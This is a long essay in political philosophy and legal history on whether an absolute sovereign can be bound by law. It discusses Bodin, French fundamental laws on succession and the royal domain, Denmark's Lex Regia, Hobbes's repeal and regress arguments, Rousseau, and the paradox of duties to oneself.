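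Bodin's king therefore has duties but faces no human punishment for breaching them. This fits awkwardly with Bodin's claim, in his chapter on magistrates, that the commands of ordinary law are "but mockeries" without a magistrate and a punishment behind them. A believer could reply that God will punish the king, but someone who doubts that may wonder how far these duties still limit the king.

Bodin evidently thought that these limits would still affect how kings behaved. He considered flatterers who tell princes that they may take their subjects' goods more dangerous than the people who take them, because the flatterers "show the lion his claws". A king who believes that he is stealing may hesitate, and so may his councillors.

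### Why nobody can share sovereignty

The ancient historian Polybius had praised Rome for combining monarchy, aristocracy and popular government, and some of Bodin's contemporaries saw France in the same way, with the king, the high court of Paris and the Estates General as its three parts. Bodin called this opinion absurd and treasonable. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he held that the chief mark of a sovereign is the power to give law to everyone without anyone's consent. If the prince, the nobles and the people each had this power, each would have to take laws from those they were supposed to command, so there would be no subjects and therefore no real sovereign.

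Bodin draws different conclusions in the French and Latin versions of the book. In the French, he says such a state is really a democracy, so people who call it mixed have misclassified it. In the Latin version of 1586, he says the result would be anarchy, because nobody would be willing to obey. This is a prediction about how people behave, so it needs evidence from actual states.

The argument works well against a state in which several bodies can each legislate alone on everything. If the king bans the export of grain on Monday and the nobles permit it on Tuesday, a grain merchant cannot know what the law is. The argument is weaker if the king, nobles and commons must all agree before anything becomes law, because none of them can then command the others alone, and each must obey the laws they enact together. It is also weaker against a state in which one body controls trade and another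 controls marriage, since each can obey the other in the other's field.

Bodin usually dealt with apparent exceptions by reclassifying them. He treated the Swiss cantons as separate sovereign states in an alliance, despite their common assemblies and treasury, because they recognized no single power that made law for all of them. According to Tooley's summary, he regarded Germany as an aristocracy because the emperor was subject to the Diet, the imperial assembly. Each classification may be right. But if every state that divides its powers is counted as either several states or a state of some simpler kind, sovereignty is indivisible by definition, and the claim is of little use in judging whether a divided government can last.

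Bodin also argues that just as God cannot create a second God equal to himself, a sovereign cannot make a subject his equal without destroying his own sovereignty. This shows at most that a king who shares his power is no longer the only sovereign, not that sharing power is impossible.

### Franklin, Holmes and Lee

Modern scholars disagree about how seriously to take the limits. Julian Franklin, in *Jean Bodin and the Rise of Absolutist Theory* (1973), describes a king who has every power a state can legitimately use, and whom nobody may lawfully resist or depose even if he violates higher law. Franklin recognizes two kinds of limit in Bodin. Rules of natural law protect individuals, and other rules, such as the Salic law of succession and the ban on disposing of the royal domain, protect the crown itself. His reading fits Bodin's account of remedies, since the merchant who has lost his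 silver can only petition and wait for God.

Stephen Holmes, in *Passions and Constraint* (1995), argues that the limits on Bodin's king make him stronger, because a ruler who accepts restraints can get more done. Several passages support Holmes. Bodin says that a prince who keeps his own laws is feared and respected, and that nothing undermines his authority so much as contempt for them. When the Estates or the high courts ratify an edict, people are more likely to obey it, although the edict would have been valid anyway.

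But these advantages do not fully explain the limits, because Bodin requires the prince to keep faith even when doing so hurts him. If the limits were only a means to power, a king who could default once, secretly and at a large profit, would have no reason not to. Natural equity still forbids the default. Holmes's reading explains why a clever king would accept most of the limits, but Bodin thought they bound foolish kings too.

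Daniel Lee, in *The Right of Sovereignty* (2021), interprets sovereignty as an indivisible bundle of legal rights that states derive from the law of nations, which therefore also limits them. This makes the sovereign the holder of a legal position rather than someone outside the law. Bodin gives Lee some support when he says that all princes are subject to "certain human laws common to all nations". But near the end of the same chapter, he says that the law of nations binds a prince no more than the prince's own enactments, which do not bind him at all. The two statements are compatible only if the common laws that bind the prince are those that natural law already requires, such as the rule that agreements must be kept.

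## Could an absolute king change the law that made him king?

Bodin held that, besides contracts and natural law, a king was bound by laws "annexed and united to the Crown", which he could not infringe. His example was the Salic law, under which only men could inherit the French throne, and only through the male line. French lawyers came to call such rules fundamental laws.

Succession laws are a better test than contracts of the argument that a sovereign cannot be bound by laws it can repeal. A contract binds Bodin's king because natural law requires everyone to keep agreements. Bodin also thought that nature forbade women to rule, but the French succession rule went further and excluded men descended from kings through a daughter. At least that part of the rule was human law, so if it limited the king, he was limited by a human law.

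### Three rules about the crown

Male succession started as a practice. When Louis X died in 1316, his brother eventually took the throne ahead of Louis's daughter. In 1328 the French nobles preferred Philip of Valois, a cousin of the last king, to Edward III of England, whose claim came through his mother. Lawyers only later connected the practice with the Salic law, an early Frankish code that kept women from inheriting certain land but did not mention the crown.

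The second rule protected the royal domain, the lands and revenues that belonged to the crown. In the Edict of Moulins (1566), Charles IX recalled his coronation oath to preserve the domain and allowed only two exceptions. A king could grant land to a younger son, but it would return to the crown if the son's male line died out. He could also sell land to pay for a war, but the crown could always buy it back. Charles told his courts not to register any other grant. Yet in 1571 he signed away some of his rights over the royal forests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bodin, then a prosecutor on a forestry commission, had objected that the forests belonged to the people and that the king had only the use of them.

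The third rule, that the king must be a Catholic, was the newest and the most disputed. In 1584 the death of Henry III's last brother made Henry of Navarre, the leader of the French Protestants, heir to the throne. In July 1588 Henry III issued an edict of Catholic union that he called inviolable and fundamental, and the Estates General confirmed it in October. Such labels proved little by then, because the king had granted limited toleration in a "perpetual and irrevocable" edict in 1577 and revoked it in 1585 in another edict described the same way.

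After Henry III's assassination in 1589, many Catholics refused to accept Navarre, and some wanted to give the crown to the king of Spain's daughter. On 28 June 1593 the Parlement of Paris, a high court that also registered royal edicts, ruled that any treaty giving the crown to a foreign prince or princess would be void because it would violate the Salic law and the other fundamental laws. The judges also said they wanted a king who was both Catholic and French. Navarre, who was French, became a Catholic four weeks later.

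### Could Charles VI give France away?

Charles VI of France suffered from long bouts of madness. In the Treaty of Troyes (1420), he recognised Henry V of England as his heir and passed over his own son, the dauphin. If the kingdom had been Charles's property, this would have been harsh but not obviously impossible, since owners sometimes disinherit their sons.

Jean de Terrevermeille, a jurist from the south of France, had worked out an answer in about 1419, when the dauphin's father was already controlled by the dauphin's enemies. He distinguished an heir from a successor. An heir receives a dead man's property, and the owner can often choose his heir in a will. A successor to the crown receives a public office from the custom of the realm, not from the dead king. The king therefore cannot bequeath the crown, and he cannot disinherit his eldest son because the son does not receive it as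 an inheritance.

Later supporters of the dauphin used this against the treaty. Jean Juvénal des Ursins, a bishop who served him after he became Charles VII, wrote that a king has only the administration and use of the crown during his lifetime. A parish priest is in much the same position. He may live in the parsonage and collect the tithes, but he cannot leave the parish to his nephew in his will.

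The argument did not settle the matter at the time. Both the Parlement of Paris and the Estates accepted the treaty, and in 1422 Henry V's infant son became king in Paris. Charles VII retook the city by force only in 1436. If he had lost the war, French jurists might well have found reasons why the treaty was valid.

### Bodin's two reasons

Bodin argues that a king cannot infringe the fundamental laws because his claim to majesty is founded on them and because his successor can always annul whatever he does against them.

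The first reason is incomplete. A king who reigns because of the Salic law would undermine his own claim to the throne if he declared that the law had never been valid, but he might accept that it made him king and still want to change it for the future. Similarly, a club president may owe her position to the election rules and still have the power to amend them before the next election. Bodin also needs the premise that the powers of the crown do not include power over the succession, which Terrevermeille's account of the crown as an office provides.

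But elsewhere in the same chapter, Bodin says that a people can give someone absolute power outright, including the power to "order the succession". He adds that power given on conditions is not properly sovereign, unless the conditions are those of divine and natural law. A French king could not order the succession, so it seems he held his power on a condition and was not fully sovereign.

Bodin's best reply is that the Salic law only identifies who holds the king's power and puts no condition on it. This works for the succession but not for the royal domain, because a ban on selling forests doesn't identify who is king.

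The second reason is stronger than it looks, because Bodin also held that a king's laws lapse at his death unless the next king confirms them. Suppose a king has a daughter and a nephew, his brother's son, and decrees that women may inherit the crown. When he dies, the decree needs his successor's confirmation, so somebody must first decide who the successor is. If it is the nephew, he will let the decree lapse. The daughter can confirm it only if she is already queen, but she is queen only if the decree has already taken effect. The old rule therefore prevails unless something other than the decree supports her claim.

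The king in this example lacks the legal power to change the Salic law, so his decree has no effect, but he has not disobeyed anyone. The repeal argument has trouble with this case because its first premise, that the sovereign can repeal every positive law, is false of him. The no-superior argument also has trouble with it, because the Salic law is not an order that somebody gives to the king.

A defender could restrict the first premise to laws that the king or his predecessors made. The repeal argument would then still work for edicts about cloth and grain, but it would no longer show that the king is above all human law. Alternatively, the defender could say that a king who cannot repeal every law is not the real sovereign, and try to identify who can repeal the rest.

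The rule protecting the royal domain is again the harder case, because Charles IX issued the Edict of Moulins, and a later king could presumably repeal an edict. Royal lawyers would have answered that Charles had only put an older rule in writing. But even an older rule about land does not support the king's title as the rule of succession does.

### Philip V gives up his claim

Between April 1711 and March 1712, Louis XIV lost his son, his eldest grandson and the elder of his two great-grandsons. The new heir was two years old. Another grandson, Philip V, was next in line by birth, and he had been king of Spain since 1700. Britain was at war with France partly to keep the two crowns apart, and it demanded that Philip renounce his claim to the French throne.

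The French foreign minister, Torcy, warned the British that such a renunciation would be void. He wrote that the nearest prince succeeds by a law that only God can abolish, so neither that prince nor the king can change the order of succession. The British minister Henry St John replied that people in Britain believed a prince could give up his rights voluntarily. Philip renounced his claim in November 1712. In March 1713 Louis accepted the renunciation, and the Parlement registered it.

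If the crown is an office, Torcy was clearly right that Louis could not pass over the next in line. Whether Philip could renounce his own claim is less clear, since people can usually decline an office. But Philip also renounced the crown for his descendants, whose right to it would have come from the law rather than from him. On Terrevermeille's theory, the renunciation might therefore exclude Philip but not his sons.

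The question mattered in practice to Philippe, Duke of Orléans, Louis XIV's nephew, who was next in line if the renunciation held. In January 1717, while Orléans was regent, France signed a treaty with Britain and the Dutch that guaranteed the new order of succession. Nobody had to test that order, because the child king, Louis XV, survived and had a son in 1729.

### Louis XIV's other sons

Louis XIV also had two surviving sons by his mistress Madame de Montespan, the Duke of Maine and the Count of Toulouse, whom he had legitimated. In July 1714 he decreed that if every legitimate prince of the house of Bourbon died out, the crown would pass to these two and their male descendants. The Parlement registered the edict on 2 August. Some of its chambers then objected to petitions in which the two men called themselves princes of the blood, so in May 1715 Louis ordered every court to give them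 the title.

On the day the Parlement registered the edict, Louis signed a will that provided for a regency. The will made Orléans only the head of a council and gave Maine charge of the young king's education and command of his household troops. Louis died on 1 September 1715, and the judges opened the will the next morning.

*Recueil général des anciennes lois françaises*, edited by Isambert, Decrusy and Taillandier, prints the minutes of that session. Orléans claimed the regency by birth and under the laws of the kingdom, and asked the judges to rule on that claim separately from the will. They declared him regent before lunch. In the afternoon they let him choose the council and gave him command of all the troops, including the king's guard, which left Maine in charge of only the king's education. Orléans promised to follow the council's majority except on appointments and favours. He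 said he wanted to be independent in order to do good, but that they could bind him as tightly as they liked to keep him from doing harm.

The crown's law officers avoided calling the will invalid. They argued that by "head of the council" Louis XIV must have meant "regent", and pointed out that Louis XIII's wishes for the previous regency had not been followed either. Orléans said that the dying Louis XIV had told him that if anything in the will was not right, "it will be changed". So the judges set aside much of the will without ruling that a king's commands lose their force when he dies.

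The will concerned only the regency, so Maine and Toulouse kept their place in the succession. Three princes of the blood petitioned against that place. The brothers asked the king to wait until he came of age, or at least to consult the Estates before ruling on the succession. In July 1717 the regent's government, acting in the name of the seven-year-old Louis XV, cancelled the brothers' right to succeed.

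According to the edict, the nation itself would have the right to choose a new dynasty if the existing one died out. The fundamental laws put the king in a "happy powerlessness" to alienate the domain, and he was even less free to dispose of the crown. The edict also said he did not need to consult the nation, since he was only cancelling a grant made without consulting it. Maine and Toulouse could keep some of their honours in the Parlement for life, but could no longer call themselves princes of the blood.

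"Powerlessness" is the language of disability, and the edict states a disability about as clearly as any edict an absolute king ever signed. But in its operative clause the king both "revokes" and "annuls" the grant. If Louis XIV had lacked the power to make the grant, it was void from the start and there was nothing to revoke. Lawyers often use two verbs out of caution, and the drafters may have done so here.

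As Bodin had predicted, a successor annulled what his predecessor had done against the fundamental laws. I would not put much weight on this as a test, though. The grant would have taken effect only if every legitimate Bourbon had died, so cancelling it was unlikely to deprive anyone of the throne, and it pleased powerful princes.

Despite the ban on alienating the domain, the government put small pieces of it up for sale or pledge a month later, in August 1717, to retire some of the debts left by Louis XIV's wars. According to the edict's preamble, earlier kings could alienate domain land when a war required it, so the king should be all the more able to do so to restore trade. Isambert and colleagues print this edict a few pages after the one about happy powerlessness.

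### Who could stop a living king?

Louis XIV lived for more than a year after his edict of 1714 and suffered no penalty for it. The Parlement might have refused to register the edict, but it did as he asked. Judges who resisted a king also risked losing their posts. In 1771 Louis XV exiled the members of the Paris Parlement and had his chancellor replace them. A sceptic could fairly say that the fundamental laws were only good advice, which a living king was free to ignore.

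This objection would be decisive if the fundamental laws imposed duties and a duty needed a sanction. A disability doesn't need a sanction, but it does need officials who treat the attempted act as void when somebody tries to rely on it. If a priest bequeaths his parish, no one has to punish him, as long as the bishop ignores the will.

A change to the succession takes effect only after the king's death, when he can no longer exile a judge or send in a regiment. The judges who had registered Louis XIV's edict while he was alive changed the regency he had arranged the day after he died. A sale of domain land takes effect during the king's lifetime, when he needs the buyer's money and the officials who should refuse the sale work for him. This difference probably explains much of why kings repeatedly sold domain land but never managed to give away the crown.

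Even a sale or gift of domain land was never completely secure, because a later government could challenge it. In 1659 Louis XIV gave his chief minister, Cardinal Mazarin, the county of Ferrette and several lordships in Alsace, which the crown had acquired only eleven years earlier. A report to the National Assembly of 14 July 1791, printed in the Archives parlementaires (the records of the French assemblies), attacked the gift as illegal, although Mazarin and his heirs had by then been able to collect the rents for 132 years. A purchaser who knew of this risk had a reason to offer less.

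The people who enforced these rules also had their own reasons for doing so. Orléans wanted to act without restrictions, and the judges wanted a say in politics, which he promised them. Contrary to the regress argument, this did not make the Parlement the real sovereign, because the judges could not act until somebody brought them a will or an edict.

### The one law a Danish king could not repeal

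Frederik III of Denmark, an absolute king, wrote the limit down himself. He outmanoeuvred the nobility in 1660, after ruinous wars with Sweden. According to Aarhus University, the council of the realm was dissolved, the charter restricting him was discarded, and the three estates swore an oath to him. In January 1661 they signed an act that made his power absolute and hereditary. The King's Law of 14 November 1665 then served as a constitution, although no king had it printed until 1709.

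The eighteenth-century English traveller William Coxe wrote in *Travels in Denmark* that, under Denmark's royal law, the king stood above human laws and could make, interpret and abrogate them. He could annul every law that he or his predecessors had made, "excepting this royal law". The preamble to the law, known in Latin as the *Lex regia*, forbids both Frederik himself and his descendants to change or repeal it, secretly or openly. *The Royal Statutes*, a page by the Danish royal museum Kongernes Samling, lists three obligations that remained. The king had to worship God according to the Lutheran Augsburg Confession, keep the kingdom undivided and never diminish his own power.

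The last of these is odd, because it limits the king by forbidding him to accept limits. Its practical purpose is to protect the power of future kings, much as the French rule protected the domain. Without it, a weak king might sign a new charter to please the nobles, and his son would inherit less power.

The repeal argument is stronger against the King's Law than against the Salic law. No French king had made the rule that put him on the throne, but Frederik made the King's Law himself, and his order not to repeal it rested only on his own authority. His successors held the same office, and Innocent III had said that an equal has no command over an equal. Frederik's lawyers could have answered that no single king could give back part of a power the estates had granted to his whole line, but the estates had not written the clause about repeal.

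In 1848 Frederik VII gave up absolute power, and in June 1849 he signed a constitution that divided power between the king and a parliament. *Lex Regia (Konge-Lov)*, an unofficial translation of the King's Law, notes that the constitution repealed the law except for the rules of succession and a few other articles. Under one of those articles, a prince living in Denmark still needs the king's permission to marry.

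Under the law of 1665, Frederik VII had no power to give up absolute rule, so the 1849 constitution was void, though hardly anyone has drawn that conclusion. His ministers wanted the constitution, an elected assembly had voted for it, and the next king did not try to annul it. The restriction had depended on someone who would treat a king's surrender of power as void, and by 1849 nobody both wanted to do that and could.

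## Why did Hobbes hold that nobody can bind himself?

Bodin's king could ignore his own edicts, but he had to pay his debts and could not change the succession. Hobbes removed both restrictions. He left England for Paris in 1640, as Parliament was attacking the king's taxes and ministers, and published *De Cive* in 1642, the year the English Civil War began. *Leviathan* followed in 1651, two years after the execution of Charles I. In both books Hobbes argues that a sovereign is not subject to the laws it makes, but his arguments differ slightly.

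### Two sentences about repeal

Hobbes makes the argument in two sentences of *Of Civil Laws*, chapter 26 of *Leviathan*. He argues mostly from repeal, saying that a sovereign who can free himself from a law by repealing it was already free of it. He then adds that nobody can be bound to himself, because "he that can bind, can release", so someone bound only to himself is not bound.

Hobbes held that nobody can bind himself because a person who is owed something can release the debtor. This argument would hold even if nobody had ever repealed a law. If a baker owes a miller ten pounds, the miller can demand the money or forgive the debt. If the baker "owes" himself ten pounds, he is also the creditor and can forgive the debt whenever he likes. Hobbes says in *De Cive* that such an obligation would be "meerly in vain", though some modern philosophers defend duties to oneself.

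"He that can bind, can release" is not always true, since the baker bound himself by borrowing and only the miller can release him. Hobbes must mean that whoever has the right to performance, such as a creditor, can release the person who is bound. His conclusion then depends on the word "only", because a sovereign whose laws bound him to his subjects would need them to release him. So Hobbes has to show that a sovereign never owes his subjects anything.

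In chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, Hobbes describes laws as artificial chains that people have fastened at one end to the sovereign's lips and at the other to their own ears. The chains are weak in themselves and hold only because breaking them is dangerous. The sovereign has no chain fastened to his own ears, and he is in no danger if he breaks a law, because he does the punishing.

### Bound to whom?

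Hobbes's subjects create their sovereign by an agreement with one another, in which each authorises everything the sovereign will do. The sovereign is not a party to it, and in chapter 18 of *Leviathan* Hobbes argues that no separate covenant with his subjects could bind him either. He could not have made one with the people as a body, because until they have a sovereign they are only a crowd of individuals. If he had made one with each of them, those covenants would become void once he took power, because any act a subject called a breach would be one that subject had authorised. And if subjects disagreed about whether the sovereign had broken his word, there would be no judge to decide between them, so they would have to settle the matter by force.

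This mostly rules out promises that a ruler makes in order to become sovereign. Bodin's king was already on the throne when he borrowed silver from the merchants of Lyon. For that case, *De Cive* argues that the city, Hobbes's word for the state, cannot be obliged to a citizen, because the citizen could release it. He does so whenever the city wishes, since the city's will includes the will of every citizen. On this argument, the merchants forgive the loan as soon as the king decides not to repay it.

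The merchants may have authorised the king to refuse payment without having forgiven the debt, because authorising what somebody does is different from wanting it oneself. Hobbes draws much the same distinction in the preceding article, where he says that giving someone the right to command whatever he likes is different from promising to do whatever he commands.

A defender of Hobbes could rely on how much the subjects authorised instead of on wills. A merchant might sign a power of attorney so wide that his agent could cancel even the agent's own debts to him. A court would be suspicious of the document, but if the merchant meant it, the agent could use it. Hobbes thought that subjects do mean to grant this much power, because a narrower grant would not bring them peace. But then his conclusion about contracts depends on how much power a ruler needs to keep the peace, and no longer follows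 simply from what it is to be bound.

Hobbes also drops Bodin's protection of property. In *De Cive*, he argues that nobody owns anything until there is a state to protect it, so a subject's title excludes his neighbours but not his ruler. Chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, *Of Those Things That Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution of a Commonwealth*, lists the view that a subject's title also excludes his ruler among the doctrines that destroy states.

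### Judges above judges

That chapter also contains the regress argument, in which every judge set above the sovereign needs another judge above him, "and so continually without end".

Hobbes makes an earlier version of this argument in *De Cive*, where it covers limits of every kind. He says that whoever sets limits on a person must have greater power than that person. That greater power is either unlimited or limited by a still greater one, and the series eventually reaches a power limited only by the combined strength of the citizens.

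Hobbes applies the idea to something like a written constitution. Suppose the founders of a state meet, agree on certain articles, set punishments for breaking them, and go home. If they are going to meet again, their assembly is sovereign. If they have dissolved for good, either the state has dissolved too, or they have left somebody with the power to punish offenders. Hobbes says this person's power must be absolute, because a man who can punish anyone he pleases can make people do anything he pleases. But the founders may have allowed him to punish only those who break the articles. Hobbes would presumably ask who makes sure that he punishes nobody else, which starts the regress again.

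Waldron notes that some of Hobbes's opponents were already trying to solve the problem by multiplying institutions, citing James Harrington's *Oceana* (1656). Harrington compared government to two girls sharing a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses. In his republic, a senate debates and proposes laws, and an assembly of the people accepts or rejects them. The senate has little reason to propose an unfair law that the people will refuse, so nobody has to supervise it.

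Hobbes had joked that the word LIBERTAS on the towers of Lucca made its citizens no freer from service to the state than people in Constantinople. Harrington replied that the greatest pasha in Constantinople held his life and his estate at the sultan's pleasure, while even the poorest landowner in Lucca could lose either one only by law. Harrington also compared lawmaking to sharing a cake, where one person cuts and the other chooses. This method works better for making laws than for enforcing them, because once the senate and people have agreed on a law, something else must stop the senators from breaking it.

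Gregory Kavka, in *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986), made the more general reply that the parts of a government can limit one another without any of them being at the top. Hobbes assumes that a line of judges either ends with someone whom nobody can judge or never ends, but it can also form a loop. If a state has a finite number of officials, and each of them has another who can judge him, then anyone who follows the line upward must eventually meet the same official twice. For example, a legislature may be able to remove corrupt judges, while the judges can punish a legislator who takes bribes. Hobbes's phrase "greater power" makes this hard to see because it suggests that power has a single scale, as height does, when in fact two people can each have power over the other in different matters.

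Jean Hampton held that the people have final authority, since they keep the power to remove their rulers. *Hobbesian Sovereignty and the Rights of Subjects* (Curran, 2019) quotes her remark that chapter 21 is all about when subjects may prudently renege on the contract that created the sovereign. If so, even Hobbes's ruler depends on the people's judgment. Hobbes would probably answer that a people who can meet and dismiss their rulers are the real sovereign, like the founders who plan to meet again. But that answer concedes that the ministers who collect taxes and command soldiers are under the law, and that only an electorate that does neither is above it.

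### The prediction about civil war

Hobbes needs a further reason to rule out circles of this kind, and his reason is political. He says "powers divided mutually destroy each other". If half the country claims that the sovereign has broken the law and the other half denies it, each side may take up arms to enforce its view. In England, an assembly controlled the money, the king commanded the army, and making a law required the consent of both and of a third body. Hobbes calls this three factions rather than one government. He compares it to a man he had once seen with another man growing out of his side, and says the comparison would have been exact if there had been another on the other side.

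Hobbes's evidence that divided power leads to civil war is mixed. He blames Rome's civil wars on the fact that neither the Senate nor the people claimed the whole power. But he says the trouble began with Tiberius Gracchus, who became tribune in 133 BC, when the republic was, by the traditional dating, more than 370 years old. Undivided monarchies also have civil wars, often over who should be monarch, as England did in the Wars of the Roses.

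One of Hobbes's examples counts against his repeal argument. The Athenians had made it a capital offence to propose renewing their war for the island of Salamis, so Solon pretended to be mad and made the proposal in verse to the crowd that followed him. Hobbes tells the story to show that even a very small limit on a state's power is dangerous. He says that the Athenians "bound themselves", but by his own argument they were free of the rule all along, since they could repeal it whenever they pleased. However, an assembly can repeal a law only if somebody proposes it, and a citizen who proposed lifting this ban would have come dangerously close to proposing the war.

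Hobbes also warns kings against giving up a power in the hope of taking it back later, because foreign rulers will support anyone who holds them to the promise. William the Conqueror swore to respect the liberties of the Church, and a century later the pope backed Thomas Becket against Henry II. So Hobbes knew that promises could restrain a king in practice, which is why he thought kings should not make them.

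Waldron thinks Hart's later reply did not refute this political side of the argument. He is writing about international bodies, but his worry applies to states as well. If two agencies can overrule each other, people will want somebody above both to settle their disputes. A circle of checks avoids this best when each body has the last word on different questions, though the bodies can still disagree about which of them should decide a particular question.

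### The limits Hobbes kept

Hobbes says sovereigns are subject to natural law, because it is divine and no man or state can abrogate it. This is consistent with the repeal argument, which frees the sovereign only from rules he can repeal. However, the sovereign answers only to God for obeying natural law, according to chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, *Of the Office of the Soveraign Representative*.

Hobbes applies this to King David, who had his soldier Uriah killed. He says David wronged God but not Uriah, because Uriah had given David the right to do what he pleased.

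Hobbes also denies that subjects can use their own reading of natural law against the sovereign. According to *Of Civil Laws*, the sovereign's appointed judges interpret natural law, and books of moral philosophy have no authority of their own. But a judge's mistake does not change natural law or bind later judges. Hobbes imagines an innocent man who runs away because he fears a powerful enemy and corrupt judges. A court later acquits him but confiscates his goods. Hobbes says no number of precedents could make this a correct reading of natural law, because it punishes the innocent.

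Subjects also keep the right to preserve themselves. Even a justly condemned man may refuse an order to kill himself and may resist those who come to kill him, and a suspect need not confess without an assurance of pardon. This limits what the subject owes without limiting the sovereign's right to punish him, so in Hobbes's account an execution and the condemned man's resistance to it can both be just.

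Obedience also ends when the sovereign can no longer protect his subjects. Curran argues that this makes his authority conditional, and that the subjects must judge for themselves whether he still protects them. Susanne Sreedhar, whom she is answering, thinks these rights are politically harmless because a ruler can tolerate a few refusals. Curran seems right that somebody has to judge whether protection has ended, and that the sovereign is a poor choice. But a sovereign who loses power by failing to protect his subjects has not been legally bound, because he has not broken any of his own laws.

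Chapter 21 comes closer to binding the sovereign, because it lets a subject sue him over a debt, a piece of land, a service or a penalty if the dispute rests on an existing law. The sovereign appoints the judges. Hobbes reasons that a sovereign who makes a claim under a law declares that he wants only what that law gives him, so the lawsuit does not go against his will. If he claims something by virtue of his power instead, nobody can sue. *De Cive* says that lawsuits against the ruler are about what he has been willing to allow, not what he has the right to do.

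Under Hobbes's theory, the merchants of Lyon could sue for their silver and might win, but the king could end the suit by saying that he was keeping the silver by virtue of his power. Bodin gave them a right that the king could not cancel, though no human judge stood above the king to enforce it.

In the same chapter, Hobbes explains why a sovereign cannot grant away an essential power, such as raising money, and remain sovereign. A sovereign who makes such a grant could have given up the sovereignty in plain words and did not, so Hobbes reasons that he must have misunderstood what the grant would do.

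That explanation fails for a king who understands the consequences and says so in the grant. To make this grant void as well, Hobbes has to hold that a king can give away the whole of his sovereignty but not an essential part. The king could not remove this limit by repealing a law. Wagner (2019), in *Laws Living and Armed*, goes further and reads Hobbes as giving subjects a duty to keep sovereignty absolute even if the sovereign tries to legislate otherwise.

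Hobbes let the reigning monarch choose his heir, a power French lawyers had denied their kings. In Hobbes's theory, a rule of succession that the king could not change would put somebody else's will above his. But a king's choice of heir takes effect only when he is dead, and in chapter 26 Hobbes says that the lawmaker is the person by whose authority a law continues, not the person who first made it. The dead king's choice therefore needs the new king's authority, but the new king has that authority only because of the choice. A French king's decree on the succession is circular in the same way. Hobbes could reply that the subjects agreed in advance to accept the dead king's choice. Then the rule that his word settles the succession comes from their agreement, and no living sovereign commands it.

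### Ruling through law

David Dyzenhaus and Larry May have used some of these passages to argue that Hobbes's sovereign is not absolute. According to Curran, they hold that the sovereign must obey natural law, which limits what he can legitimately enact. The limits concern procedure and perhaps also content. May stresses equity, which rules out arbitrary or unreasonable laws. Hobbes writes in chapter 30 that a sovereign is as much subject to equity as the humblest of his people.

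Curran finds this persuasive but incomplete, because limits of this kind depend on the ruler's conscience. Sir Robert Filmer, who defended the divine right of kings, also gave the king fatherly duties without reducing his power. Her objection is fair for equity, but it is weaker against Hobbes's rule that a sovereign must make his laws known. A secret decree obliges nobody, however clear the sovereign's conscience is, and he cannot escape this procedural requirement by keeping the repeal secret.

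The requirement is easy to satisfy, however, and a sovereign who publishes his decrees can enact almost anything. Wagner agrees that Hobbes thought of government as a matter of laws, officials and procedures, but she argues that these strengthen a sovereign who remains above the law and may also act outside it. Her reading fits chapter 21 better, because there the sovereign can stop a lawsuit by relying on his power instead of the law.

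### When the people are the sovereign

Jean-Jacques Rousseau applied the argument to popular sovereignty in *The Social Contract* (1762). His sovereign is the whole body of citizens, who make the laws together and must obey them as individuals. In Book I, chapter 7, he says that the maxim that nobody is bound by a promise to himself does not excuse the individual citizen, because an obligation to oneself is different from an obligation to a group one belongs to. But the people as a whole have nobody else in the state to be obliged to, so they cannot impose on themselves a law that they may not break. He concludes that no fundamental law binds them, including the social contract.

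Rousseau's argument is Hobbes's with the people in place of the king, and in one respect it works better. Hobbes had to explain how a merchant in Lyon could will the cancellation of a loan he had made. Under Rousseau's theory, the merchant is a member of the assembly that cancels the loan, although he may have voted against cancelling it.

Rousseau also lets the people bind themselves to foreign states, because they deal with those states as one individual deals with another. But they cannot promise to give away part of themselves or submit to another sovereign. Within the state, he separates the government from the sovereign. He writes in Book II that nobody need ask any longer whether the prince is above the law, since the prince is a member of the state. A minister who takes a merchant's silver without legal authority therefore breaks a law that he cannot repeal.

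Rousseau thought that subjects needed no guarantee against the people, because a body cannot want to hurt all its members. But it can easily want to hurt some of them, which he tried to prevent by requiring every law to be general. Under this rule, the assembly may not pass a law that cancels only the state's debts to certain named merchants. It could still cancel the whole public debt, and the merchants of Lyon would lose their silver along with the state's other lenders.

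## If you can repeal a rule, does it bind you meanwhile?

Hobbes's repeal argument depends on the premise that anyone who can free himself from a rule whenever he likes is already free of it. This premise applies to everyone, not just lawmakers. If it is true, a man who promises himself to give up smoking has bound himself to nothing, since he can release himself at any time. Moral philosophers call this the paradox of duties to oneself, and they have examined the premise more closely than the political writers who relied on it.

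### Singer's three claims

The American philosopher Marcus Singer started the modern debate with a short article, "On Duties to Oneself" (1959). He was asking what people can owe to themselves, which is different from having duties about themselves. A surgeon who must sleep before an operation owes this to her patients, although the sleep is her own. Daniel Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* (2020), quotes the three claims Singer relied on, which are roughly these:

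1. If one person has a duty to another, the second has a right against the first.
2. Whoever has a right against somebody can give it up and so release him from the duty.
3. Nobody can release himself from a duty.

Each claim sounds like a truism. If Anna promises Ben that she will water his tomatoes, Ben has a right that she do it. He can release her by telling her not to bother, but she can't release herself. Suppose that Anna also has a duty to herself. The first claim implies that she has a right against herself, and the second implies that she can give up that right and so release herself from the duty. But according to the third claim, nobody can release themselves from a duty. So if all three claims are true, there are no duties to oneself. Singer thought that talk of promising oneself something was a figurative way of expressing determination.

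Kant noticed the same contradiction in 1797, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* quotes alongside Hobbes's. He kept duties to oneself anyway, because he thought there would be no duties at all without them. His solution, according to the entry's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself*, was that one part of the mind binds another.

Singer needed his first two claims to show that people could release themselves from duties to themselves, but a sovereign can repeal laws simply because it is sovereign. The repeal argument therefore needs only his third claim. Many of Singer's critics don't dispute that claim and argue instead that we cannot waive what we owe to ourselves. The legal counterpart of a duty we cannot waive is a rule the sovereign cannot repeal, such as Bodin's rule that agreements must be kept. Such rules limit a sovereign, but they don't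 show that it is bound by the laws it can repeal.

### Duties that nobody can waive

Kant's defenders usually distinguish two kinds of duty. A debtor's duty to pay, which they call juridical, concerns his actions but not his motives, and the creditor can enforce or waive it. The duty to care about other people also concerns motives, and nobody can waive it, because nobody can stop mattering at will. If duties to oneself resemble the duty to care about others, Singer's second claim does not apply to them.

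Muñoz objects that this gives up most of what made them duties. Somebody can normally demand that a duty be performed, and he thinks that if nobody can, it is only good advice. His objection applies to kings as well. Baldus's prince owed it to his honour to live by the laws, but no merchant could rely on that duty in court.

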